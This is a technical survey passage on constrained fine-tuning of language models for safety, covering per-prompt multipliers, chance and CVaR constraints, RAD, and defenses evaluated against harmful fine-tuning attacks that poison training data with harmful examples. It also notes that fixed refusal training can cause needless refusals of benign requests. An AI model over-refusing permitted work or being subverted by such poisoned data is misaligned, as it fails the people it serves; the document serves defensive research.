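$$\alpha \max\Big\{0,\ v_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{2\alpha}\Big\}^2 - \frac{\lambda_i^2}{4\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-policy example, with a multiplier of zero, Policy A (objective 2, cost 1) now scores $2 - \alpha$, and Policy B (objective 0, cost $-1$) still scores 0. Any $\alpha$ above 2 selects B, the only policy that meets the limit, and the bound equals the best achievable objective.

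Expanding the square gives $\lambda_i v_i + \alpha v_i^2$ as long as $v_i \ge -\lambda_i/2\alpha$. Below that point the expression is constant, so an example well inside its limit earns no further credit. The weight that training puts on reducing the violation is therefore

$$\max\{0,\ \lambda_i + 2\alpha v_i\}.$$

The squared part takes effect as soon as there is a violation but weakens as the violation shrinks, so on its own it would usually let the policy settle slightly beyond the limit. The multiplier supplies the weight still needed when $v_i$ reaches zero.

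*The Augmented Lagrangian Methods* (2025), a survey, explains that this construction can restore strong duality in non-convex problems where the ordinary Lagrangian fails, if the penalty strength can also be adjusted. In *AL-CoLe*, Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025) prove a version of this result for machine learning under fairly mild conditions, such as continuous losses and an objective that is bounded below. They tested the method on a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, with limits on how much race and gender may affect the prediction. The multipliers oscillated less than with the ordinary Lagrangian, and switching the defendant's gender changed 1.5% of predictions, down from 7.6%.

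These results assume that training almost fully optimizes the model for each setting of the multipliers. That would be far too slow for a language model, so Hounie and colleagues take one optimization step at a time.

### How training alternates

Each step of training works as follows.

1. The algorithm draws a batch of examples and computes each one's loss and violation in the same pass through the model.
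2. It adds a step size times $v_i$ to the multiplier of each example in the batch. If the example is well inside its limit, the multiplier shrinks toward zero instead.
3. It updates the model's parameters once, using the weights above, and draws the next batch.

The multipliers add one stored number per example. On a task that ranks text passages, a pass through the training data took a mean of 910 seconds with separate constraints and 939 seconds with an average constraint. The difference is within the normal variation between runs.

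The published settings suggest that the multipliers contributed little compared with the squared penalty. In the safety runs, $\alpha$ was 1,000, the step size for the multipliers was 1, and training passed through the data ten times. If an example stayed 0.1 over its limit throughout, the squared penalty would give it a weight of 200 immediately. Its multiplier, if it started at zero, would reach only 1 by the end.

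An experiment on the ranking task supports this reading. When Hounie and colleagues reduced the step size from 0.1 to 0.001, where the multipliers hardly move, the relevance score stayed between 0.724 and 0.743. The ordinary Lagrangian depends entirely on multipliers, and its score fell from 0.711 to 0.488 as the step size went from 1 to 0.001. The results are better evidence for penalizing each example separately, as RePO also does, than for giving each its own multiplier. The paper does not include a run with the squared penalty and no multipliers, which would settle the question.

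### Loosening a limit at a price

Some limits are too strict for particular examples. For instance, an annotator may have labelled a harmless prompt as unsafe, and forcing the model to refuse it could damage answers to similar prompts. An ordinary multiplier would keep increasing the weight on such an example as long as the violation lasted.

Hounie and colleagues let training loosen each limit by an amount $u_i \ge 0$ and charge $\beta u_i^2$ for it:

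$$\min_{\theta,\,u}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\ell_i(\theta) + \beta u_i^2\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_i(\theta) \le u_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

At the best solution, the gain from loosening a limit slightly more equals the extra charge. The gain is $\lambda_i$ and the extra charge is $2\beta u_i$, so

$$u_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{2\beta}.$$

An example that easily meets its limit has a multiplier of zero and keeps the original limit, while an example with a high multiplier gets a looser one. The algorithm doesn't have to store the $u_i$, because they have the same effect as rescaling the multipliers and the penalty, and shrinking each multiplier slightly at every update.

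In the earlier example with a benign and a harmful prompt, the per-prompt constraint allowed full answers to the harmful prompt 25% of the time. With $\beta = 10$, the relaxed limit would allow 26%, and with $\beta = 1$ it would allow 36%. The benign prompt has a multiplier of zero, so its answers would not change.

The quadratic penalty has a drawback for safety because it is almost zero for small relaxations. Every example with a positive multiplier gets some relaxation, including ordinary unsafe prompts that the model could learn to refuse. A linear penalty, $\beta u_i$, would leave a limit unchanged until its multiplier reached $\beta$. Support vector machines, an older type of classifier, use a linear penalty to tolerate a few misclassified points.

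### Results on safety

For the safety task, Hounie and colleagues started from Llama-7B, an open model they had already trained on 1,000 long instruction examples. They took about 12,000 unsafe prompts from BeaverTails, in three categories covering violence, financial and property crime, and privacy violations. They kept only examples that more than two annotators had labelled without disagreement.

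They measured refusals on 600 held-out prompts from the same categories and counted a response as a refusal if it began with one of a few set phrases, such as "I cannot". A cost model from the Safe RLHF project rated responses to a second set of prompts. For helpfulness they used AlpacaEval, in which GPT-5.1 compared each model's answers to ordinary instructions with the starting model's answers. The win rates in the table are corrected for answer length. The starting model scores 50% because it is compared with itself.

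| Training | Unsafe prompts refused | Rated harmless | AlpacaEval win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.0% | 29.9% | 50.0% | 0.00 |
| Average constraint, threshold $-0.32$ | 39.7% | 56.8% | 49.6% | 0.34 |
| Average constraint, threshold $-0.28$ | 70.0% | 88.0% | 44.2% | 0.41 |
| Average constraint, threshold $-0.24$ | 100.0% | 96.4% | 41.2% | 0.17 |
| Separate constraints | 99.8% | 96.6% | 45.0% | 0.15 |
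| Relaxed, $\beta = 20$ | 73.0% | 76.6% | 46.8% | 0.10 |
| Relaxed, $\beta = 5$ | 21.0% | 45.8% | 49.9% | 0.09 |

A separate constraint for each prompt made the model refuse almost all unsafe prompts and lowered its win rate by 5 percentage points. The strictest average constraint made the model refuse just as reliably but lowered its win rate by about 9 points. With SafeDPO, which trains directly on preference data, the model refused at most 74.7% of unsafe prompts, and its win rate at that setting was only 15.7%.

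The relaxed runs recovered some of the lost helpfulness but made the model much less safe. Even with $\beta = 20$, the model failed to refuse on more than a quarter of the unsafe prompts, far more than a few mislabelled examples could explain.

Hounie and colleagues also report the mean violation among the worst 5% of test examples, a measure known as conditional value at risk. It was 0.09 with separate constraints and 0.31 with an average constraint. Since the limits apply to log-probability per token, a ten-token refusal that falls short by 0.09 is about 41% as probable as the limit requires, and one that falls short by 0.31 is less than 5% as probable.

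This comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. Its average-constraint model had a KL divergence of 0.38, which matches the run with the loosest threshold, and that run refused only 40% of unsafe prompts. The paper doesn't report a tail figure for the average-constraint run with the strictest threshold, which refused all of them.

### Do stricter averages remove the worst violations?

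Hounie and colleagues report that neither tightening the average constraint nor putting a higher fixed penalty on violations removed the largest violations. Their most detailed evidence comes from a search task.

In this task, a small model called ModernBERT scores ten passages for each query, and only one of the passages answers the query. The objective is to rank shorter passages higher, which saves computation when a language model later reads them. The constraint requires the correct passage to outscore every wrong one by a set margin. The relevance score in the table is the average of one divided by the correct passage's rank, so it would be 1 if that passage always came first.

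| Training | Mean violation, worst 5% | Length objective (lower is better) | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average constraint, margin 50 | 112 | 1.7 | 0.505 |
| Average constraint, margin 100 | 145 | 40.3 | 0.637 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 0.1 | 224 | 2.4 | 0.394 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 1 | 112 | 43.6 | 0.594 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 10 | 21 | 81.5 | 0.619 |
| Separate constraints, margin 3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.743 |

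Doubling the average margin did not reduce the worst violations. As in safety compensation, the model met the stricter average by widening the margin on easy queries, while on hard ones the correct passage still scored far below an incorrect one.

The result for fixed penalties is less clear-cut than the paper's text suggests. Raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 10 reduced the worst violations to about a tenth of their size, but they remained far larger than with separate constraints, and the length objective was much worse.

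On safety, tightening the average constraint worked much better. Changing the threshold from $-0.32$ to $-0.24$ raised the refusal rate from 40% to 100%. Refusals to different unsafe prompts are nearly the same text, so a model that learns to refuse some of them may easily learn to refuse the rest. Queries in the search task have less in common.

The third task was tool calling, in which a model must decide whether to use a tool, ask for missing information or admit that it cannot help. With an average constraint, Llama-3.2-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters, had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 87.1 on requests it could not fulfil and 60.2 on requests that needed a follow-up question. Separate constraints lowered the first score to 79.1 but raised the second to 77.2, and the overall average rose from 74.8 to 78.5.

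### Why was the average objective better too?

In two of the three tasks, separate constraints improved the average objective as well as the worst violations.

| Task | Worst 5%, average constraint | Worst 5%, separate constraints | Objective, average constraint | Objective, separate constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Search | 120 | 2.4 | 42 | 8.2 |
| Tool calling | 18 | 9.4 | 7.0 | 7.5 |

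This is puzzling, because at equal thresholds the best model under the looser average constraint should do at least as well.

Hounie and colleagues explain that a single multiplier penalizes some inputs too heavily. This explanation works if a developer tightens the average constraint until the hard cases are safe. In the two-prompt example, reducing the harmful prompt's mean cost to zero with a single multiplier causes needless refusals on the benign prompt and gives an average objective of 0.51, compared with 1.03 for separate multipliers. At equal thresholds, over-penalizing easy inputs cannot be the whole explanation, because any solution that meets every per-prompt constraint also meets the average constraint, so the optimum under the average constraint is at least as good.

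Different thresholds explain the search results. The runs with an average constraint required a mean margin of 50 to 100 points, while the separate constraints required 1 or 3 points on each example. The models with separate constraints had mean margins of about 7 points at most, so they would have failed the average constraint. Large margins also directly increase the length objective. If the correct passage is longer than a wrong one and outscores it by 50 points, that pair adds a loss of about 50 before weighting, compared with about 3 at a margin of 3 points.

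Separate constraints still do better in a fair comparison, which holds relevance fixed, because no run with an average constraint came close to their relevance score. They also matched the relevance of a model trained for relevance alone, while reducing the average length of the top three passages from 74 to 67 tokens.

The tool-calling runs appear to have used the same thresholds for both methods. In those runs, the average constraint had a slightly better objective, as theory predicts, but the difference is within the variation between runs.

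Safety is the hardest case to explain, and optimization error is probably part of the reason. A model that meets an average threshold of $-0.24$ also meets the looser thresholds of $-0.28$ and $-0.32$. Yet the $-0.24$ run had a KL divergence of 0.17, compared with 0.41 at $-0.28$ and 0.34 at $-0.32$. If the runs with looser thresholds had found their best solutions, they would have done at least as well as the stricter run, apart from differences between training and test data.

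The paper also gives a conflicting divergence for the $-0.24$ threshold, 5 instead of 0.17. If 5 is correct, the case for optimization error is even stronger, because the model with separate constraints refused almost as many unsafe prompts at a divergence of about 0.2. That model would probably have satisfied the average constraint too, so training with the average constraint would have missed a much better solution.

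The choice of test data could also contribute, because Hounie and colleagues report these objectives on held-out data, and a method can have a worse objective in training but a better one on new examples. Reporting both objectives on the training data, at equal thresholds, would separate this effect from poor optimization.

### What carries over to new prompts

Each stored multiplier applies only to its own training example. After training, the developer can discard the multipliers, and safety on a new prompt depends on the model's learned parameters.

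The 99.8% refusal rate on held-out prompts shows that refusals carried over to new prompts in the three categories used for training. In an earlier attempt with PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, a dataset from the Safe RLHF project, separate constraints changed how the model treated the training examples, but results on test examples were almost identical to those of other methods. Hounie and colleagues then built the cleaner BeaverTails set, so the method's success may depend heavily on the data.

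They leave guarantees for new prompts to future work, and the existing theory does not easily extend to this case. Boero and colleagues' theorem covers $m$ average constraints, each estimated from its own sample, and holds with probability at least $1 - (2m+1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of error in each estimate. With 12,000 constraints, $\delta$ would have to be below about 1 in 24,000 for this lower bound to be above zero. Each constraint would also be estimated from a single example, which is too little to support a conclusion about other prompts.

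Training on fixed refusals also teaches the model to give the same refusal to every risky prompt, even when a partial answer or a safe alternative would be better. The limit on unnecessary refusals applies to ordinary instructions, and the paper reports no tests on harmless requests that look dangerous.

### Networks that predict the multiplier

Researchers who train simulated robots and vehicles cannot store a multiplier for every situation, because positions and speeds vary continuously. Instead, they train a second neural network, a *multiplier network*, which maps the current state $s$ to a multiplier $\lambda(s)$, so it can handle states not seen in training. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a software toolkit for safe driving research, keeps the network's output above zero with the smooth function Softplus.

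In 2021, Ma and colleagues introduced an early version of a network that sets the multiplier for each state. Gradient ascent on the network raises the multiplier in states where the expected future cost exceeds the limit and lowers it elsewhere. In theory, the multiplier grows without bound where no policy can meet the limit, so the network can also identify states in which safety is impossible. For a language model, a multiplier that kept growing could similarly indicate a mislabelled prompt or an unreachable limit.

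They tested the method on two simulated navigation tasks with obstacles. In the first, 3 of 100 test episodes broke the safety limit, compared with 52 to 73 for methods that constrain an average. In the second, 8 did, compared with 47 to 77. As expected with a stricter constraint, the policy also earned less reward, scoring 17.1 against 18.8 to 25.7 in the first task and 7.5 against 11.0 to 18.6 in the second.

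Multiplier networks are hard to train. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that even a single multiplier tends to oscillate, because its updates lag behind changes in the policy. A network makes this worse, since raising the multiplier in one state also raises it in similar states. The policy can then become too cautious near a hazard, and later updates can remove penalties that are still needed in other states.

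They make two changes. The first is a squared penalty like the one in the augmented Lagrangian, which responds to violations before the network catches up. The second is to calculate a target for each sampled state,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\{\lambda(s) + \rho F(s),\ 0\},$$

where $F(s)$ is the expected future cost and $\rho$ the penalty strength, and then train the network to match it. On eight simulated tasks, the method achieved the best overall balance of reward and safety among the methods tested. A version with the squared penalty but ordinary gradient ascent oscillated more, so the targets helped as well. The researchers prove that the multipliers converge, but the proof assumes a convex problem and a network that matches its targets exactly.

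A multiplier network for a language model would take the prompt as input. It would be most useful in reinforcement learning with a constant supply of new prompts, since a stored multiplier helps only when the same prompt comes up again. It could also spread errors between similar prompts. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen computer program might receive a high penalty because it resembles a violent request.

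Predicting a multiplier would not by itself make the answer to a new prompt safe, because the finished policy does not use multipliers when it responds. *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026) presents a method for diffusion models, which generate an output by gradually removing noise. One version keeps a multiplier for each training problem. The main version instead updates the multipliers during generation, so it can respond to violations on a problem that was not in the training data.

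## Can training limit how many prompts are unsafe, or how bad the worst are?

Training can limit either, but the main methods apply the limit to all prompts together, so they do not guarantee a safe answer to any particular prompt. A chance constraint limits how often costs exceed a threshold. A limit on *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the mean cost in a chosen fraction of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%, also accounts for how far costs exceed the threshold.

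### Frequency and severity

The table compares these measures on ten equally common cases, each consisting of one prompt and one response.

| Costs | Mean | Share above zero | Mean of worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight at $-4$, then 1 and 9 | $-2.2$ | 20% | 5 |
| Eight at $-4$, then 1 and 90 | 5.9 | 20% | 45.5 |
| Eight at $-40$, then 1 and 9 | $-31$ | 20% | 5 |
| Nine at $-4$, then 3 | $-3.3$ | 10% | $-0.5$ |

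In the second row, the worst cost is ten times as high as in the first, but the share of costs above zero is the same. In the third row, the safe responses are much safer, which lowers only the mean. In the last row, CVaR still allows some safety compensation. A cost of $-4$ offsets a cost of 3 because both belong to the worst 20%, but the other eight responses can't offset anything.

A chance constraint is equivalent to a limit on a quantile. The 95% quantile, for example, is the smallest value that at least 95% of costs do not exceed. With $q_{1-\delta}(C)$ for the quantile at level $1-\delta$,

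$$\Pr[C > d] \le \delta \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad q_{1-\delta}(C) \le d,$$

since both sides mean that at least a share $1-\delta$ of costs are at most $d$. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate why this differs from a limit on the mean. A car can take two routes, and the one with the lower mean cost also has the longer tail. A limit on the mean favors that route, although catastrophic costs are more likely on it.

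CVaR is never lower than the corresponding quantile, so a CVaR limit implies the chance constraint with the same threshold and fraction. Jung and colleagues suggest that an insurer would prefer CVaR to set premiums, while a maker of self-driving cars would want to limit the probability of an accident directly.

Writing $\alpha$ for the worst fraction, CVaR also has a formula that does not require sorting the costs:

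$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\eta \Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - \eta,\, 0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $\eta$ is the quantile where the tail begins. In the first row of the table, $\eta = 1$ gives $1 + 0.8/0.2 = 5$. No other $\eta$ gives a lower value, so if any $\eta$ brings the bracket below a limit, CVaR is below that limit too.

### Why a count of violations is hard to train on

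In supervised fine-tuning, a count of violations has no useful gradient. Suppose a loss above 0.1 counts as a violation, and a training step lowers one example's loss from 0.5 to 0.3. The example still counts as one violation. The count jumps when a loss crosses 0.1, and its slope is zero everywhere else.

In reinforcement learning, the policy samples its responses, and the probability of an unsafe response changes smoothly with the parameters. A 0/1 cost therefore works like any other cost when each response gets a single score. But violations may be rare. If one response in 1,000 is unsafe, about 90% of batches of 100 responses contain no violation and give no information about how to avoid one.

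The problem is harder for a robot or vehicle, which accumulates cost over many steps. Standard policy-gradient methods need a quantity that is an expected sum over steps, and a quantile of the total cost isn't one. Jung and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, adding a suitable extra cost to each step turns the quantile into such a sum. The extra cost depends on the policy, so they approximate it with the extra cost for a fixed policy close to the current one. Their trained policies kept the probability of a violation within the limit.

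### A smooth upper bound on the count

Entesari and Fazlyab limit how many stored safe responses become much less likely when a developer fine-tunes a model for a new task. For a prompt $x_i$ with stored response $y_i$, the degradation is

$$\Delta_i(\theta) = \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\pi_{\theta_0}$ is the model before fine-tuning. The constraint requires that $\Delta_i$ exceed a limit $\tau$ on at most a share $\delta$ of the examples.

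The proof that a small mean permits frequent large failures assumes that the degradation $\Delta_i$ is never negative. But fine-tuning can make a safe response more likely, which makes $\Delta_i$ negative, and a limit on the mean is then even weaker. If 90% of examples degrade by 0.5 and the other 10% improve by 5, the mean is $-0.05$.

To get a usable gradient, they replace the count with a ramp of slope $b$ that is never smaller than it:

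$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big\{1 + b(\Delta_i - \tau),\ 0\big\} \le \delta.$$

Every violation adds at least 1 to the sum and no example adds less than 0, so the inequality guarantees that the share of violations is at most $\delta$.

In the main experiments, $\tau = 0.1$, $b = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$. With these values each term is $\max(10\Delta_i, 0)$, and the constraint simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(\Delta_i,\, 0) \le 0.005.$$

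This limits an average, but the degradation is rectified before averaging, so the limit has the same form as RePO's penalty on rectified cost.

The simplified constraint is stricter than the 5% chance constraint. If every example degraded by 0.01, none would exceed 0.1, but the average would be twice the limit. It also restricts severity, since an example that degrades by 1 counts as much as ten that degrade by 0.1. Setting $\eta = 0$ in the CVaR formula gives

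$$\text{CVaR}_{0.05}(\Delta) \le \frac{0.005}{0.05} = 0.1,$$

so the mean degradation among the worst 5% of examples cannot exceed 0.1. The same argument with $\eta = \tau - 1/b$ shows that the ramp bound implies $\text{CVaR}_\delta(\Delta) \le \tau$ for any slope. In practice, then, the method limits severity as well as frequency.

With these settings, the ramp gives equal weight in the gradient to every example that has degraded at all. Entesari and Fazlyab also describe an exponential bound, $e^{b(\Delta_i - \tau)}$, which concentrates the weight on the worst examples. At $b = 10$, an example that has degraded by 0.5 would get about 55 times the weight of one exactly at the limit of $\tau = 0.1$.

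### Correcting each training step

Let $g(\theta)$ be the left side of the ramp constraint minus $\delta$, so the constraint holds when $g \le 0$. Let $L$ be the loss on the new task. Each training step works as follows.

1. The algorithm draws ten task examples and ten safety examples, and computes $\nabla L$, $g$ and $\nabla g$.
2. It checks whether the ordinary direction, $d = -\nabla L$, satisfies $\nabla g \cdot d \le -\kappa g$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant.
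3. If so, it uses that direction. Otherwise, it uses the closest direction that does:

$$d^\star = -\nabla L - \lambda^\star \nabla g, \qquad \lambda^\star = \frac{-\nabla g \cdot \nabla L + \kappa g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}.$$

For example, suppose the model has two parameters and is at the limit, so $g = 0$. If $-\nabla L = (3, 1)$ and $\nabla g = (0, 2)$, the ordinary direction would raise $g$. The formula gives $\lambda^\star = 0.5$ and a corrected direction of $(3, 0)$. The model keeps learning the task through the first parameter, which doesn't affect the constraint.

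Entesari and Fazlyab set $\kappa$ to the inverse of the learning rate. For a small step, the change in $g$ is then at most about $-g$. If the constraint has slack, one step may use all of it, and if the model violates the constraint, one step should bring it back to the limit. The weight $\lambda^\star$ is recalculated at every step, whereas the multiplier in Safe RLHF builds up gradually in response to past violations.

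These guarantees assume exact values of $g$ and its gradient, but training uses noisy estimates. With ten safety examples per batch, a single response that degrades by more than 0.05 is enough to violate the estimated constraint. The AdamW optimizer also rescales each parameter's step, which can change the corrected direction. The researchers suggest a small buffer to allow for sampling noise.

The extra gradient roughly doubles the time per step, from 137 to 282 milliseconds on Qwen-3.5-4B. A version with an ordinary multiplier used less compute and reached similar task accuracy, but its responses were harmful more often on two of the three tasks.

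### Harmful fine-tuning on three models

Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on an attack that puts harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. They first fine-tuned each model on 5,000 prompt-response pairs labelled safe in BeaverTails. They then trained it on 1,000 examples. Half were harmful requests with harmful answers, and half came from an ordinary task, either SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive), AG News (sorting news by topic) or GSM8K (school mathematics).

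Each finished model answered 700 new harmful prompts, and a moderation model scored the answers. An answer counted as harmful if it scored above 0.4 in any harm category. The table shows the share of harmful answers for SST-2. Results after the attack are averages over three random seeds.

| Model | Original | After safety training | Attack, no defense | Attack, with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
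| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0% | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4% | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% |

In all three cases, the constraint served its purpose of keeping the model about as harmful as it was before the attack. But the safety training had already made two of the models considerably more harmful than the originals, so the constraint kept them at that higher level.

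The defense also remained effective as the attack grew stronger. When the harmful share of the data rose from 5% to 50%, Qwen-3.5-4B's rate of harmful answers on SST-2 rose from 31% to 34% with the defense and from 43% to 55% without it.

Task accuracy on SST-2 stayed above 95% for all three models. On GSM8K, the constraint cost more.

| Model | Correct before attack | Correct, no defense | Correct, with constraint | Harmful, no defense | Harmful, with constraint |
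|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 17.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% | 63.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 25.0% | 30.0% | 32.5% | 68.1% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 35.5% | 26.8% | 89.4% | 79.4% |

Two other defenses, SafeLoRA and AsFT, restrict the directions in which fine-tuning can change the model's weights. They produced about as few harmful answers as the chance-constrained method, but on Qwen-3.5-4B their GSM8K accuracy was below 14%. The main advantage of the chance-constrained method is therefore that the model learns more of the task at a similar level of harm.

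The constraint controlled the worst cases less consistently. For Qwen-3.5-9B on SST-2, it kept the share of harmful answers steady, but the 90th percentile of the harm scores rose from 0.78 before the attack to 0.84. SafeLoRA kept the 90th percentile at 0.77.

### Why a 5% tolerance can coexist with 34% harm

The 5% tolerance applies to stored safe responses that become noticeably less likely than before the attack, while the 34% is the share of new harmful prompts that Qwen-3.5-4B answered harmfully. The model already answered 35% of those prompts harmfully at the start, and the constraint does not require any improvement.

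A model can become much less safe without violating the constraint. A limit of $\tau = 0.1$ allows the probability of a stored response to fall by about 10%. But any single response of several sentences has a tiny probability, so nearly all of the model's probability is on other responses. The model could shift much of that probability from other refusals to harmful answers without changing the probability of the stored response.

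This happened to some extent in another experiment with Antibody, a defense that changes both the safety training and the later fine-tuning. Antibody's safety training reduced Qwen-3.5-4B's share of harmful answers to 20%. When Entesari and Fazlyab applied their constraint to that model during the SST-2 attack, the share rose to 38%. They acknowledge that likelihood on the stored responses did not fully capture the additional safety, and suggest that this model may have needed a tighter $\tau$.

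The tolerance also had little effect on harm. Varying it from 1% to 20% for Qwen-3.5-4B on SST-2 left the share of harmful answers between 30% and 32%, with no clear trend, so a developer can't set an acceptable rate of harmful answers by choosing $\delta$. Lowering the slope from 10 to 1 makes the bound much stricter, because nearly every stored response must become about 2.5 times as likely as before. Yet harmful answers fell only from 32% to 30%.

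Entesari and Fazlyab propose that future work apply the chance constraint to scores of the model's own responses. This would directly limit harm in generated text, although errors in the scorer could make the limit inaccurate.

### Training on the worst responses

Reinforcement learning with CVaR works with generated text. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) have the policy respond to a batch of prompts and then update it using those responses. They use the full batch at first, so that the policy can learn from good responses, and gradually reduce the share to a chosen fraction with the lowest scores.

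They tested this on two tasks, completing film reviews positively and continuing text without toxicity. On the most negative review openings, GPT-2 trained this way averaged a sentiment score of $-0.44$, compared with $-1.16$ for ordinary RLHF and $-2.61$ for the original model. The text became slightly less fluent by one standard measure. These scores are averages over difficult prompts, so they do not show how bad the worst responses to each prompt were.

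Training on only the worst responses wastes most of the data, as *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out. An algorithm that samples responses normally and keeps only the worst 1% discards 99 of every 100.

Chaudhary and colleagues select the worst responses from the whole batch, so a difficult prompt is more likely to supply them. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead take the worst fraction of responses to each prompt and then average over prompts. In terms of cost, the two measures are

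$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big(C(Y,X)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big(C(Y,x)\big)\big],$$

where the first pools random prompts and responses, and the second treats only the response as random inside the brackets.

In the earlier example of two equally common prompts with costs of $-10$ and 5, the pooled mean of the worst half is 5. The worst halves within each prompt have means of $-10$ and 5, which average to $-2.5$, so the safe prompt again offsets the unsafe one. The pooled measure is never lower than the per-prompt average, because taking the worst share from each prompt is one way of taking that share overall, and the pooled measure uses the share with the highest mean cost.

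Liu and colleagues also make the size of the worst fraction an input to the model, so a developer can change it after training. A second network predicts the threshold $\eta$ for each prompt and fraction. They trained Pythia-70M, a very small model, on fractions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it on the values in between.

On a safety task, the original model's mean safety score in the worst 20% of responses was $-2.83$. The adjustable model scored 8.54, about the same as a model trained for the worst 20%. A model trained for the worst 90% scored 5.57.

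Adjusting the fraction may be unnecessary for this task. A model trained only for the worst 10% scored within 0.1 of the adjustable model at every fraction tested, including the worst 80%, where one might expect it to do worse. The case for adjusting the fraction was stronger on film reviews, but the differences were smaller than the variation between seeds. Liu and colleagues add that no field using CVaR has a generally accepted procedure for choosing the fraction.

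### Comparing whole cost distributions

Chaudhary et al. and Liu et al. combine helpfulness and safety into a single score or optimize only one of them. Chittepu et al.'s method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), keeps Safe RLHF's separate reward and cost but replaces its limit on mean cost.

RAD is based on *first-order stochastic dominance*. Suppose a developer sorts the costs of the reference model's responses and does the same for the trained policy. The trained policy has the better distribution in this sense if its cost is no higher at any quantile, from the safest responses to the most dangerous. Many pairs of distributions are not comparable in this way, because one is better at some quantiles and worse at others. RAD therefore measures the total improvement,

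$$G_w = \int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\theta(q),\ 0\big)\,dq,$$

and requires $G_w \ge \kappa$. $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ and $Q_\theta(q)$ are the quantiles of the two cost distributions, $w(q)$ is a weight chosen by the developer, and $\kappa$ is now the required improvement.

The weights connect RAD to *spectral risk measures*, which are weighted averages of the quantiles:

$$\rho_w(C) = \int_0^1 w(q)\,Q_C(q)\,dq.$$

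Equal weights give the mean. A weight of 10 on the worst tenth and 0 elsewhere gives the CVaR of the worst tenth. Other choices, such as $w(q) = 2q$, use the whole distribution but give more weight to high costs.

### What the RAD constraint guarantees

RAD's constraint guarantees a reduction in the chosen risk measure only if the trained policy isn't worse than the reference model at the quantiles that matter. Let $H_w$ be the total deterioration, calculated like $G_w$ but over the quantiles where the trained policy has the higher cost. Chittepu and colleagues show that

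$$\rho_w(C_{\text{ref}}) - \rho_w(C_\theta) = G_w - H_w.$$

The constraint requires $G_w$ to be large but places no limit on $H_w$. With equal weights, this makes it looser than the corresponding constraint on mean cost, which requires $G_w - H_w \ge \kappa$.

For example, suppose every response of the reference model has a cost of 0, while half the trained policy's responses have a cost of $-20$ and half have a cost of 20. Then $G_w = 10$, which meets the requirement of $\kappa = 10$ used in the experiments. The mean cost is still 0, but half the responses are now clearly unsafe. The constraint allows this case, although the trained policies may end up far from it, since Chittepu and colleagues report that $H_w$ typically approaches zero as training converges.

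Training follows a loop similar to that of Safe RLHF.

1. The policy gives two responses to each prompt, and the cost model scores them.
2. The algorithm pools the costs across prompts, calculates their quantiles and compares these with the reference model's.
3. It calculates how much $G_w$ would grow if each quantile fell slightly. A smoothed comparison based on *optimal transport*, which matches one distribution to another at the least total cost, makes this calculation stable.
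4. Each response earns a bonus for every quantile that its cost does not exceed, in proportion to the growth from the third step.
5. The algorithm makes responses with a high reward plus bonus more likely and adjusts the multiplier on the bonus.

With CVaR weights on the worst tenth of responses, every response at or below the 90% cost quantile gets the same bonus. Making an already safe response safer therefore doesn't increase its bonus, much as with a rectified cost whose zero point moves with the distribution.

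### RAD's results

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings and compared each with Safe RLHF at a mean-cost threshold of $-10$. The table shows the share of responses to BeaverTails test prompts that the cost model rated safe. It also shows the shares of HarmBench prompts on which GPT-4o-mini judged RAD less harmful than Safe RLHF, equally harmful or more harmful.

| Weighting | Rated safe | Less harmful | Tie | More harmful |
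|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| Around the 90% quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| Worst tenth (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| Wang, from insurance pricing | 96% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |

Safe RLHF's responses were rated safe 93% of the time, compared with 55% for the starting model. Five weightings did better than Safe RLHF by 1 to 4 percentage points. Equal weights and the single quantile did worse on average, and the single quantile's results varied by about 10 points between seeds.

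The intended trade-off was clearest in the CVaR version, which had a higher mean cost than Safe RLHF but lower costs in its worst tenth. It also won fewer comparisons on reward, as did the linear and single-quantile versions. The other four versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

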